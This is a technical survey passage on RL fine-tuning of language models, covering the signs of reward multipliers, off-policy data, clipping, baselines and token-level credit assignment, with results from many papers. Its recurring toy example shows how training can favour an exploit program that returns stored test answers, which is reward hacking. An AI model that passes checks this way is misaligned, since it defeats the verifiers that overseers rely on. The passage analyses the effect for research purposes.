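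Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the signs in on-policy training with a verifier. Positive-only training gave each correct response a multiplier of +1 and dropped the incorrect ones, while negative-only training gave each incorrect response −1 and dropped the correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight responses to each, then measured Pass@K on MATH and on AIME 2025, a harder competition:

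| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME, Pass@1 | AIME, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Negative-only training, which never reinforces correct answers, nearly matched GRPO on a single attempt on MATH and kept the base model's success rate over 256 attempts. Positive-only training lowered the 256-attempt rate by 5.7 points. On a separate competition test with 30 problems, negative-only training and GRPO differed by 3.3 points, which is one problem. Weighted REINFORCE uses both signs, with a multiplier of +0.1 for correct responses and −1 for incorrect ones.

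This result is surprising because positive-only and negative-only training have the same objective. The first maximises the total probability of correct responses and the second minimises the total probability of incorrect ones, which is equivalent because the two totals sum to 1. With 0/1 rewards, both use the multiplier $r-b$, where the baseline $b$ is 0 for positive-only training and 1 for negative-only training. Weighted REINFORCE uses a baseline of 0.91 and scales the multiplier by 1.1. A constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so the differences in the table must come from sampling noise, finite steps and details such as clipping.

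In the toy model, sampling noise affects positive-only and negative-only training differently. If the model samples only A, reinforcing it lowers B's probability from 0.25 to 0.17, although B passes the same tests. The model is then more likely to sample A again, which can widen the gap. If it samples only C, the penalty raises the probabilities of A and B equally. Positive-only training thus favours whichever correct responses happen to be sampled, while negative-only training limits the direct effect of chance to the incorrect ones. This fits the measurements by Zhu and colleagues, in which the entropy of the model's output (a measure of its variety) fell rapidly under positive-only training and stayed near the base model's under negative-only training.

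Zhu and colleagues also stress that a penalty raises the logits of the other options in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose A and C start at 0.4 and B and D at 0.1. A step of −1 on C raises A to 0.58 but B only to 0.11. Negative-only training therefore relies on the model's existing probabilities. If B, the exploit, had started at 0.4 and A at 0.1, B would have received most of the gain.

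This suggests that penalties alone should work best for a model that is already good at the task. Sampling noise also supports this. The mean square of the multipliers is $p$ for positive-only training and $1-p$ for negative-only training, where $p$ is the success rate. If the score functions are of similar size, negative-only updates are much less noisy than positive-only updates at $p=0.9$ and much noisier at $p=0.1$.

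*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 40.8 to 68.7 with negative-only training, 70.3 with positive-only training, and 71.0 with both signs under DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, however, Qwen stayed at its starting score of 1.5 with negative-only training, while it reached 24.8 with positive-only training and 42.6 with both. Llama started at 0.8 on SynLogic and scored 0.0 with negative-only training, 13.0 with positive-only training, and 21.0 with both. Negative-only training preserved entropy on the puzzles, but the extra variety didn't lead to correct answers.

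Initial skill isn't the whole explanation, though. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either sign alone helped, but less than both together. For a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, either sign alone made performance worse. With Qwen3-8B-Base, positive-only training led the model to guess answers without working through the problem, and negative-only training ended in garbled text. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbling to the same redistribution that Zhu and colleagues praise, because repeated penalties move probability away from likely tokens and some of it eventually reaches irrelevant ones.

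Instability is the main practical objection to large penalties. Zhu and colleagues report that negative-only training deteriorates after hundreds of steps, while Weighted REINFORCE does not. *NGRPO* (2025) found that training with fixed multipliers became less stable as the negative multiplier grew relative to the positive one, and that shrinking the negative multiplier reduced exploration. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), which updates the probability of a response without its prompt, negative-only training reached 86% accuracy in a third of the steps that standard reinforcement learning needed, but its outputs later became so long that they hindered further training.

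The best balance between positive and negative examples also varies. Tang and colleagues scaled positive and negative advantages separately on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best validation results when the positive ones had half the weight of the negative ones, compared with a tenth in Weighted REINFORCE. They also found that the ratio mattered far more than the absolute size of the weights. In open-ended question answering, where no verifier can check correctness, it may help to give positive examples more weight. On one test set in *EAPO* (2026), a language-model judge scored the answers 0.783 after positive-only training and 0.544 after negative-only training, although the negative-only model's answers overlapped more with the reference text.

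## How the source of the responses changes each signal

GRPO usually trains on-policy, on responses that the current model has just produced, while DPO and KTO usually train offline, on a fixed dataset of responses from people or other models. When GRPO beats DPO or KTO on a benchmark, the reason could therefore be the multiplier, the source of the responses, or both.

Many training runs fall in between and use stale responses, which an older copy of the model generated. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) gives two practical reasons: rewards for code or web tasks can take minutes or hours to arrive, and a strictly on-policy algorithm has to discard each response after one update.

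### The same multiplier on fixed data

REINFORCE estimates the gradient of expected reward because it averages over the model's own responses. Suppose the responses come from another distribution $\mu$ instead, and the multiplier is still the reward minus a baseline $b$. The average update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,(r(x,y)-b)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

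This is the gradient of a weighted log-likelihood. It equals the gradient of expected reward only while the model matches $\mu$, so the two gradients differ once training moves the model away from $\mu$.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which training on a fixed dataset leads the model to the wrong action. Three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the dataset contains them in the proportions 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the mean reward is 0.58. In a model with one logit per action, the average update to each logit is the action's share of the data times its advantage, which gives −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. These updates don't depend on the model, so they stay the same throughout training. The second action's logit always grows fastest, and the model converges on that action instead of the third, which has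 the highest reward.

On-policy training can recover even if its first update is the same. As the policy chooses the second action more often, the average reward rises towards 0.8 and that action's advantage shrinks to zero. The third action still has an advantage of about 0.2, so with exact gradients and enough steps, the policy comes to favour it.

Fixed data affects DPO differently from policy-gradient methods because DPO doesn't estimate the gradient of expected reward. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the dataset compares every response often enough, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the relative frequency of the pairs. But real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the loss doesn't directly constrain the rest.

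### Importance ratios and clipping

The standard correction multiplies each term by an importance ratio, the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\Big]$$

If the median program A makes up 25% of the data and the model now produces it 40% of the time, each copy of A gets a weight of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6. This correction is right on average but can be extremely noisy. If each token of a 200-token response becomes 5% more probable, the ratio of new to old probability for the whole response is about 17,000. PPO and GRPO therefore use a separate ratio $\rho$ for each token, which gives a biased estimate that is reasonable only while the current model is close to the one that generated the data.

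Clipping limits how far a batch of responses can push the model. PPO maximises the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A$, where $A$ is the advantage. The resulting multiplier on a token is

$$w=\begin{cases}\rho A&\text{if } A>0 \text{ and } \rho\le1+\epsilon,\ \text{or } A<0 \text{ and } \rho\ge1-\epsilon\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token in the correct program A has an advantage of +1. The token had probability 0.50 when the older model produced it. If its probability is now 0.55, the ratio and the multiplier are both 1.1. If its probability is now 0.65, the ratio is 1.3 and clipping sets the multiplier to zero, although the response is still correct. Clipping applies only when the probability has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours, so a token with an advantage of −1 that has risen from 0.50 to 0.65 keeps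 a multiplier of −1.3.

Yao and colleagues tested the importance ratio and clipping separately by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with stale responses. Removing the ratio made almost no difference, which makes sense because most unclipped tokens have ratios close to 1. Removing clipping as well made training collapse. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning without making it unstable, except when all the data came from the initial model.

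Clipping requires a record of the old policy's probabilities. *ASymPO* (2026) addresses asynchronous training without this record. The advantages in a group still sum to zero, but positive and negative responses can have very different log-probabilities under the current model, so one set can dominate the loss and destabilise training.

### Why stale negative examples are dangerous

A fixed dataset can keep supplying a bad response long after the model has stopped producing it. In the toy model, if response C, which returns the mean, has a constant multiplier of −1, each step lowers C's logit by $1-\pi_C$ and raises every other response's logit by that response's probability. Once C is rare, its log-probability falls by about 1.3 to 2 at every step without levelling off. At a log-probability of −10, an on-policy run would sample C about once in 22,000 responses, so the penalty updates would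 practically stop, whereas an offline run penalises C on every pass through the data.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, trace this to the objective. With rewards of ±1, using the constant multiplier maximises the log-probability of good responses minus that of bad ones, which grows without limit as the probability of a bad response approaches zero. The later steps can do harm even in the toy model, where C's probability is already almost zero. Each step still raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, which moves probability towards whichever response is already most likely, even if that is the exploit B. In a real network, shared parameters can spread the damage further.

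Their algorithm, TOPR, reduces the penalty on a bad response by scaling its multiplier by the importance ratio, capped at 1. A good response keeps its full multiplier. The table shows how several methods shrink the penalty on C as its probability falls from its starting value. It assumes that the probability of the other response in the DPO pair stays unchanged, that KTO's reference point is zero, and that PPO treats the whole response as one token.

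| C's probability relative to the start | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | $e^{-40}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO, $\epsilon=0.2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 1 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| KTO, $\beta=0.1$ | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

Saturation acts much later than tapering. In a 200-token response, the ratio falls to 0.01 when each token is about 2% less probable, and to $e^{-40}$ when each is about 18% less probable. Saturation also doesn't impose a floor, because DPO's multiplier never quite reaches zero. Le Roux and colleagues prove that tapering to zero gives the objective an upper bound, and that keeping even a small fixed penalty on bad responses removes that bound.

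The main experiment in "Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" (TOPR) changes the multiplier while keeping the data fixed. Each method made one pass, without a KL penalty, over the same 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, sampled from Llama 3 8B. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, ending with mostly malformed answers. PPO stalled because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better but finished well below TOPR. The multiplier therefore matters even when every method learns from the same samples, although the setup lists a single learning rate, which may not have suited all the methods equally.

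### The baseline changes the destination

On-policy, a baseline only affects noise. On fixed data it also changes which policy the model ends up with. Arnal and colleagues work this out for a model with one logit per response. Write $V$ for the baseline and $V^\mu$ for the average reward in the data. The average update to the logit of $y$ is

$$\mu(y)\,(r(y)-V)-(V^\mu-V)\,\pi_\theta(y)$$

When $V$ is below $V^\mu$, the second term pushes each response down in proportion to its current probability, so several can keep some probability. When $V$ equals $V^\mu$, that term vanishes and the response with the largest constant push ends up with all the probability, unless there is a tie. When $V$ is above $V^\mu$, the term reinforces responses that are already likely.

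Suppose the data for the median prompt contains 30% A, 20% B and 25% each of C and D, and the verifier rewards average 0.5. With a baseline of 0, the model ends at 60% A and 40% B, the same proportions as among the correct responses in the data. A baseline of 0.4 gives 80% A and 20% B, and a baseline of 0.5 gives only A. If B, the program with stored answers, had been more common than A, the baseline of 0.5 would have given only B.

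This makes the group mean, GRPO's usual baseline, a risky choice on stale data. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH dataset with responses from a copy of the model that they updated every 250 steps. All seven runs with the mean as baseline collapsed, while seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were more stable. Among baselines below the mean, those closer to it generally gave higher accuracy. The lower-baseline method, AsymRE, also beat GRPO in this setting. The result was less decisive in a later test in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), where AsymRE averaged 48.4 to GRPO's 46.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks but scored lower on three.

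Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 to every multiplier, which is the same as adding a little supervised fine-tuning on all the samples, right or wrong. Yao et al. and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret AsymRE this way, as a pull towards the policy that generated the data.

Le Roux and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite of AsymRE, since TOPR worked best when good responses carried only 10–20% of the total weight. With rewards of ±1, a mean baseline gives good and bad responses 50% each, and AsymRE gives the good ones slightly more. The difference is probably due to TOPR's taper, which shrinks the penalty on a bad response as the model becomes less likely to produce it. This limits the damage from penalising stale responses, so the model can learn from more of them. Without the taper, good responses need more weight to offset the penalties.

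### What online DPO adds

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but builds its preference pairs during training. The current model produces several responses to a prompt, a reward model or another judge ranks them, and the algorithm takes a DPO step on the resulting pairs.

In online DPO, the mix of comparisons changes as the model changes. When the four median programs are equally likely, A against B makes up 17% of the pairs that contain two different responses. Once A and B have risen to a probability of 0.45 each and C and D have fallen to 0.05 each, the share is 69%. Most comparisons are then between the two programs the model still produces often, and fewer involve failures it now rarely produces. Training therefore depends more on whether the judge can tell A from B.

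In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) compared offline and online responses for DPO, KTO and GRPO. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on instruction-following prompts from UltraFeedback. The offline responses came from other models and the online ones from the model in training, and the same reward model scored both. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the online version of each method had a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline version. Since DPO and KTO also gain from fresh responses, comparing online GRPO with offline DPO overstates GRPO's benefit as a method. However, the source may not explain the whole difference between methods. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which online DPO closed much but not all of the gap with PPO, and Truong and colleagues found that an agent trained with DPO on its own fresh attempts still trailed GRPO.

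Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how recent the responses are, because other models' answers may also differ in quality and style. Liu and colleagues also describe online training as refreshing the reference model and offline training as keeping it frozen. Each refresh resets DPO's margins towards zero, so the multiplier doesn't saturate as it would with a frozen reference.

### Getting online results from offline data

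The choice of reference model matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues modified the offline methods in two ways. Every $k$ steps they replaced the reference model with the policy from the previous step, and they limited each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss, so tokens outside that range contribute no gradient. All three modified methods, which they call humanline variants, matched their online versions on the instruction-following test while still training on the offline data.

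Refreshing the reference model produced most of the improvement, but the methods also needed the clipping to close the gap. Compared with ordinary offline GRPO, humanline GRPO took about twice as long and online GRPO took over twelve times as long, so the paper claims a sixfold speed-up over online GRPO.

Liu and colleagues explain the result through prospect theory. They argue that training should use responses in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be, and that clipping imitates the way people's perception distorts probabilities. This assumes that findings about monetary gambles carry over to text, which the experiments don't test. The changes could also help simply because they keep the multipliers active and limit extreme updates.

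Training on the quarter of the offline data that the initial model was least likely to generate gave significantly worse results. The successful offline data was therefore already fairly close to what the model might have written, and the results don't show that every kind of offline data would work.

A second experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a verifier. Sampling new responses 64 times less often, in batches 64 times as large, made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. Humanline GRPO with the same stale batches reached 59.3% on MATH500, equal to fully online training. Training collapsed when the reference was refreshed at every step, although this had worked for instruction following. Refreshing it every 12 to 24 steps was stable. Liu and colleagues call the match with online training an empirical regularity and do not guarantee that it holds elsewhere.

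### Comparisons that change both factors

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, compared how DPO and PPO reach their final behaviour. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback with each method and recorded each finished model's answers to a separate set of prompts. At intervals during training, they checked whether the current update would make those answers more likely by taking the dot product of the update's gradient and the gradient for the answers.

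The dot product stayed clearly positive for DPO, so training moved towards the final answers throughout. PPO's updates were mostly orthogonal to that direction and sometimes slightly opposed to it. Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO follows stable targets, like supervised learning, while PPO's targets move as it explores. They also found that the push on preferred responses dominated early in DPO training, and the push on rejected responses dominated later.

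DPO used fixed pairs and PPO used fresh samples, so DPO's targets may be stable because of the data rather than the loss. In the three-action example, an ordinary advantage on fixed data also pushes in the same direction at every step. Applying the same measure to online DPO, or to PPO on a fixed dataset, would help separate the effect of the data from that of the loss.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, examined which methods still perform well on unfamiliar material. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on both Reddit posts and news articles. The scores are the percentage of summaries that GPT-5-nano preferred to a human-written reference. All the preference methods started from the fine-tuned model in the top row.

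| Training on Reddit data | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

The news scores support a weaker claim than Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that offline methods over-specialise and that GRPO prevents this. DPO, PPO and GRPO score within two points of one another on news, and GRPO's gap between Reddit and news is small mainly because it did 27 points worse than DPO on Reddit. PPO's negative gap partly reflects a loss of skill on Reddit, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge. The order of the gaps reversed with a second model, OLMo-3-7B, where DPO's gap was 1.0 and GRPO's was 8.3.

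PPO and GRPO also learned from a reward model, while DPO and KTO learned directly from the human judgements, so the methods in this comparison differ in three ways. The choice of training data mattered more than any of these differences. When a larger model supplied the preferred summaries of news articles, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, KTO and GRPO all scored between 78 and 84 on news.

The methods still differed in how varied their summaries were. The model fine-tuned on Reddit scored 0.46 for semantic diversity. The offline methods fell to 0.07–0.08 after training on the larger model's summaries, while PPO and GRPO scored 0.22 and 0.25. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the model's own samples and to the KL penalty. The offline models had copied the larger model's phrasing and opened summaries of unrelated articles with the same sentence. The automatic judge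 didn't penalise this repetition.

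## Which parts of a response get the credit

Even with fresh responses and a well-chosen multiplier, the signal is coarse, because a response has hundreds of tokens and only some of them determine whether it succeeds. Suppose program A, the correct median function, has 200 tokens: a comment that restates the task, a function header, a line that sorts the list, and a branch that handles lists of even length. The branch separates A from D, which crashes on such lists. Credit assignment means working out which tokens caused the outcome. REINFORCE, GRPO, DPO and KTO instead compute one multiplier for the whole response and apply it to every token.

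### One multiplier for every token

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the score function is also a sum, with one term $s_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ for each token $t$. Multiplying the sum by $w$ multiplies each $s_t$ by $w$.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage when the reward arrives only at the end. From any token, the reward still to come is the final reward and the baseline is the group mean. If A's advantage is +1, its comment and its branch for even lengths both get +1. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes out the DPO gradient token by token, and there too every token in a response has the same multiplier.

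This doesn't mean that the model learns to write pointless comments. If the comment is as common in failures as in successes, its positive and negative multipliers average out over many samples. Let $V(y_{\le t})$ be the expected reward once the model has written the first $t$ tokens. For responses from the current model and an advantage $A$ equal to the reward minus a baseline,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,s_t\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(V(y_{\le t})-V(y_{<t})\big)\,s_t\big]$$

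On average, each token gets credit for exactly how much it changed the expected reward. But using the same multiplier for every token makes that credit noisy, and the noise is large when training uses only a few samples per prompt.

The noise grows with length. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, explains this by counting terms. The variance of a sum over $T$ tokens contains $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so in the worst case it grows with the square of the length. For a reward that only records pass or fail, growth is slower than that. Whatever text comes before, $s_t$ averages to zero over the model's choices of the next token, so the score functions of different tokens are uncorrelated. If the reward lies between −1 and 1,

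$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(r\sum_t s_t\Big)\le\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_t s_t\Big\|^2=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\|s_t\|^2$$

and the bound grows in proportion to the length. That is bad enough. If the outcome depends on a handful of tokens, the useful part of the gradient stays the same size while the noise accumulates, so a 2,000-token response may need around ten times as many samples as a 200-token one for an equally good estimate.

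Rewards for individual steps would reduce the noise. Each token's multiplier could then include only the rewards that come after it, since, as Jang points out, earlier rewards don't depend on the current token. Including the earlier rewards, as GRPO would, again only adds variance. The resulting error in the advantage depends only on what happened before the current turn, so it drops out of the expected gradient just as a baseline does. Mishra and colleagues calculate this error and argue that it is a bias in GRPO that grows with each turn of a conversation.

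The paper also measures the gradients of individual responses while training Nemotron-4B on GSM8K. For groups of two, four and eight responses, the gradients lay mostly along about two directions. This was inevitable for groups of two, but for the larger groups it suggests that extra responses refine an update without adding much variety to it. The paper attributes the pattern to uniform credit and to advantages that sum to zero. But responses to the same prompt also tend to be similar, which could produce the pattern by itself. A comparison with per-token advantages would help separate these two explanations.

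### Openings that responses share

Suppose a group of four programs begins with the same function header, and three of them pass. The header follows the same prompt each time, so its score function is the same vector in all four responses. The update adds the four contributions together, and the header's net multiplier is simply the sum of the responses' multipliers:

| Signal | Each passing response | The failing response | Net on the shared header |
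|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |
| DPO (one pair) | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| KTO | +0.025 | −0.025 | +0.05 |
| Positive only | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| Negative only | 0 | −1 | −1 |

When every sample in the group has the same header, the sensible net credit for the header is zero, because the group contains no evidence about whether another header would work better. GRPO, RLOO and Dr. GRPO always give zero, since their advantages sum to zero within the group. KTO gives zero only if the desirable and undesirable labels happen to balance, since a developer can't set its weights separately for each prompt. Even balanced labels cancel only at the start of training, because each response's multiplier later depends on how much the model has changed that response's probability.

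The leftover +0.05 has almost no effect if the model already writes the header with near certainty, because the header's score function is then close to zero. If the model often uses other headers, fresh samples will eventually include them and correct the leftover. A fixed dataset may never include them, so KTO and offline positive-only training can keep reinforcing an opening merely because it was common in the data.

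In GRPO, the contributions to a shared header cancel only if there is no clipping and the algorithm doesn't divide each response's contribution by its length. If several updates on the same batch have raised the header's probability by 30%, clipping at the usual limit of 1.2 removes the three positive contributions but keeps the negative one, which is now −2.25. The original GRPO also divides by length. If a 50-token success has an advantage of +1 and a 200-token failure has −1, the header's contributions then add up to 1/50 − 1/200 = +0.015 instead of cancelling.

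In DPO, the gradients of tokens shared by both responses are only guaranteed to cancel up to the first difference between the responses. *TAB-PO* (2026) illustrates this with structured data such as JSON, where both responses contain the same punctuation and field names throughout. After the first difference, these tokens follow different text, so their gradients need not cancel. DPO then raises the probability of the same content in one response and lowers it in the other, a conflict that *GAW-PO* (2026) tries to remove.

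A drawback of exact cancellation is that DPO does not directly strengthen a correct opening that both responses share, even when the model is unsure of it. *TAB-PO* adds a separate term to raise the probability of such tokens. In ordinary chat data, two answers usually diverge within a few words, so less cancels, and much of what DPO changes is near the start. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that the KL divergence between a DPO-trained model and its reference was high for early tokens and fell sharply afterwards.

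Ignoring the tokens that two responses share can make DPO perform worse. *TD-DPO* (2026) trained a model on dialogues about autism intervention to make it less sycophantic. Giving shared tokens zero weight in both responses lowered the benchmark score from 92.31 to 87.91 and made the outputs longer and more repetitive. The comparison was with the paper's own weighting scheme in one narrow domain, but it suggests that repeated words still carry useful information when their context differs.

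### Openings that only some responses share

Sometimes only part of a group shares an opening. Suppose A and two copies of D start by sorting the list. A passes, and both copies of D crash. The fourth program, B, passes by using stored answers, without sorting anything. GRPO gives the two passing programs +1 and the two crashing ones −1, so the sorting line gets +1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in total. The update makes sorting less likely, even though it is the right first step towards a median and A succeeded with it.

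A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a response, whereas an outcome reward scores only the result. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove the general result that, without clipping or division by length, GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to an algorithm that scores each shared stretch of text by the average reward of the responses containing it. Here sorting scores 1/3, below the group mean of 1/2. Sullivan and Koller also found that responses to the same prompt overlap often enough during real training for this to matter.

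The score of 1/3 is a fair estimate of how often the current model succeeds after sorting, although it comes from only three samples. It doesn't measure how often a better programmer would succeed. A good first step that the model can't yet finish therefore scores lower than the opening of an exploit that always passes, such as B's, which gets +1.

Steps that occur in many responses can distort the update in this way, which Sullivan and Koller consider a defect. Their variant, λ-GRPO, adds a normalisation factor to compensate. They report that it beat standard GRPO on reasoning benchmarks and trained about twice as fast.

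Other methods use shared openings deliberately. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) samples several continuations of the same partial response and excludes the shared part from the loss on those samples, so only the continuations get credit. Step-DPO, which *GAW-PO* describes, finds the first wrong step in a solution and builds a preference pair from a correct and an incorrect continuation of the text before it. This avoids penalising the correct steps, but a person or a strong model has to locate the error, and the algorithm has to sample new continuations.

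### Passenger actions

A habit can also appear at different places in different responses. For example, a model may often include an import statement that doesn't help a program pass but appears in some passing programs. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) call such habits passenger actions and study them in a setting where every step can be checked.

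In one paper, researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented grammar, in which each symbol can expand into certain strings and those strings can contract back into the symbol. They then trained it to contract a long word to a single target symbol. The reward was 1 if the output had the right format and ended with the target, even if the steps in between broke the grammar. Applying one rule at a time would exceed the 256-token limit on harder problems, so the model needed shortcuts. Some shortcuts are valid combinations of several rules, but others, which the paper calls spurious, don't follow from any combination of rules.

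The study compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same prompts, using four responses per prompt and three random seeds. Rejection sampling improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and finished well ahead on the hardest problems. Both methods found valid shortcuts, but rejection sampling produced far more spurious ones, which remained a large share of its shortcuts throughout training. Spurious shortcuts stayed rare under GRPO.

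Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a short calculation. In a group of $G$ responses with $n$ successes, let $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures contain some habit. Adding up GRPO's advantages over the responses with the habit gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\,\Big(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\Big)$$

so GRPO reinforces a habit only if it is more common among successes than among failures. Suppose three of four median programs pass, and two of the passing programs and the failing one contain the import. GRPO's total is 1.73 × (2/3 − 1) = −0.58. Rejection sampling discards the failure and trains on both passing programs that contain the import, so it copies the import along with the useful code.

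The contrast is less sharp over many samples. Imitating successes moves a habit's frequency towards its frequency among successes. If three quarters of programs pass, and the import appears in 67% of successes and 100% of failures, its overall frequency is 75%, so imitation would reduce it too. Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge that both methods move in the same direction with unlimited fresh samples and very small steps. GRPO does better because it uses failures to correct chance patterns in small groups.

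A habit that appears only in successes is not corrected in this way. In the median example, every program that recognises the test inputs passes, so GRPO reinforces that habit. Spurious rewrites in the grammar apparently led to failure often enough for GRPO to remove them. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model could see the target symbol. This matters because an invalid jump straight to a visible target would earn the reward.

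A further test used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify Boolean circuits within a token limit. At four levels of difficulty that required shortcuts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. Every step in the trained model's successful answers was valid. This shows that rewarding only the answer can lead to sound shortcuts in a larger model. It does not show that learning from failures was the reason, because the test had no rejection-sampling run for comparison.

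### Can a reward for the answer favour sound reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it can. Let $p_c$ be the share of responses with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the same probability for flawed reasoning (here unrelated to the KL weight). With a large group, the mean reward is $\mu=p_c\alpha+(1-p_c)\beta$, and the average GRPO advantages are

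$$\text{correct reasoning: }\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad\text{flawed reasoning: }\frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If 30% of responses reason correctly, and correct and flawed reasoning reach the right answer 90% and 30% of the time, the averages are +0.84 and −0.36. A flawed argument that happens to reach the right answer still gets +1.04, exactly as much as a sound one. It is the failures of other flawed arguments that bring the average down.

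This is the same condition as in the passenger-action calculation, with sound reasoning as the habit. Sound reasoning is more common among successes than among failures exactly when it succeeds more often than flawed reasoning does. The two papers therefore give the same account of the mechanism, and whether sound reasoning does succeed more often on a given task is an empirical question.

In mathematics, rewarding only the final answer usually improves the reasoning too. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, counting an attempt as successful only if a smaller model judged both the reasoning and the answer correct. The trained model did better for every number of attempts up to 1,024. This challenges the earlier finding that training on verifiable rewards improves single attempts but not Pass@K, the chance of at least one correct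 answer in K attempts, since the base model may have reached many of its right answers by bad reasoning. The conclusion depends on the smaller model's judgements, and the researchers checked only some of these by hand.

The assumption fails when a shortcut is more reliable than an honest attempt. Suppose 90% of responses to the median prompt are honest attempts, which pass 60% of the time, and 10% return stored answers, which always pass. The average advantage is −0.08 for an honest attempt and +0.75 for a stored answer. The theorem's conclusion is then reversed, and each update shifts the model towards returning stored answers.

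### Value functions and process rewards

The most direct remedy for coarse credit is to estimate how each step changes the chance of success. PPO's value function makes these estimates. If it predicts a reward of 0.4 before A's branch for even lengths and 0.9 after it, the branch gets +0.5, while the opening comment, which changes nothing, gets about zero. Mishra and colleagues estimate that the extra network for the value function doubles the memory and computation needed for training.

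Per-token credit is only as accurate as the predictions it relies on, and these are hard to learn from one reward per response. PPO did not clearly outperform GRPO in the summarisation experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, but the two methods' runs also differ in many other details, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of per-token credit.

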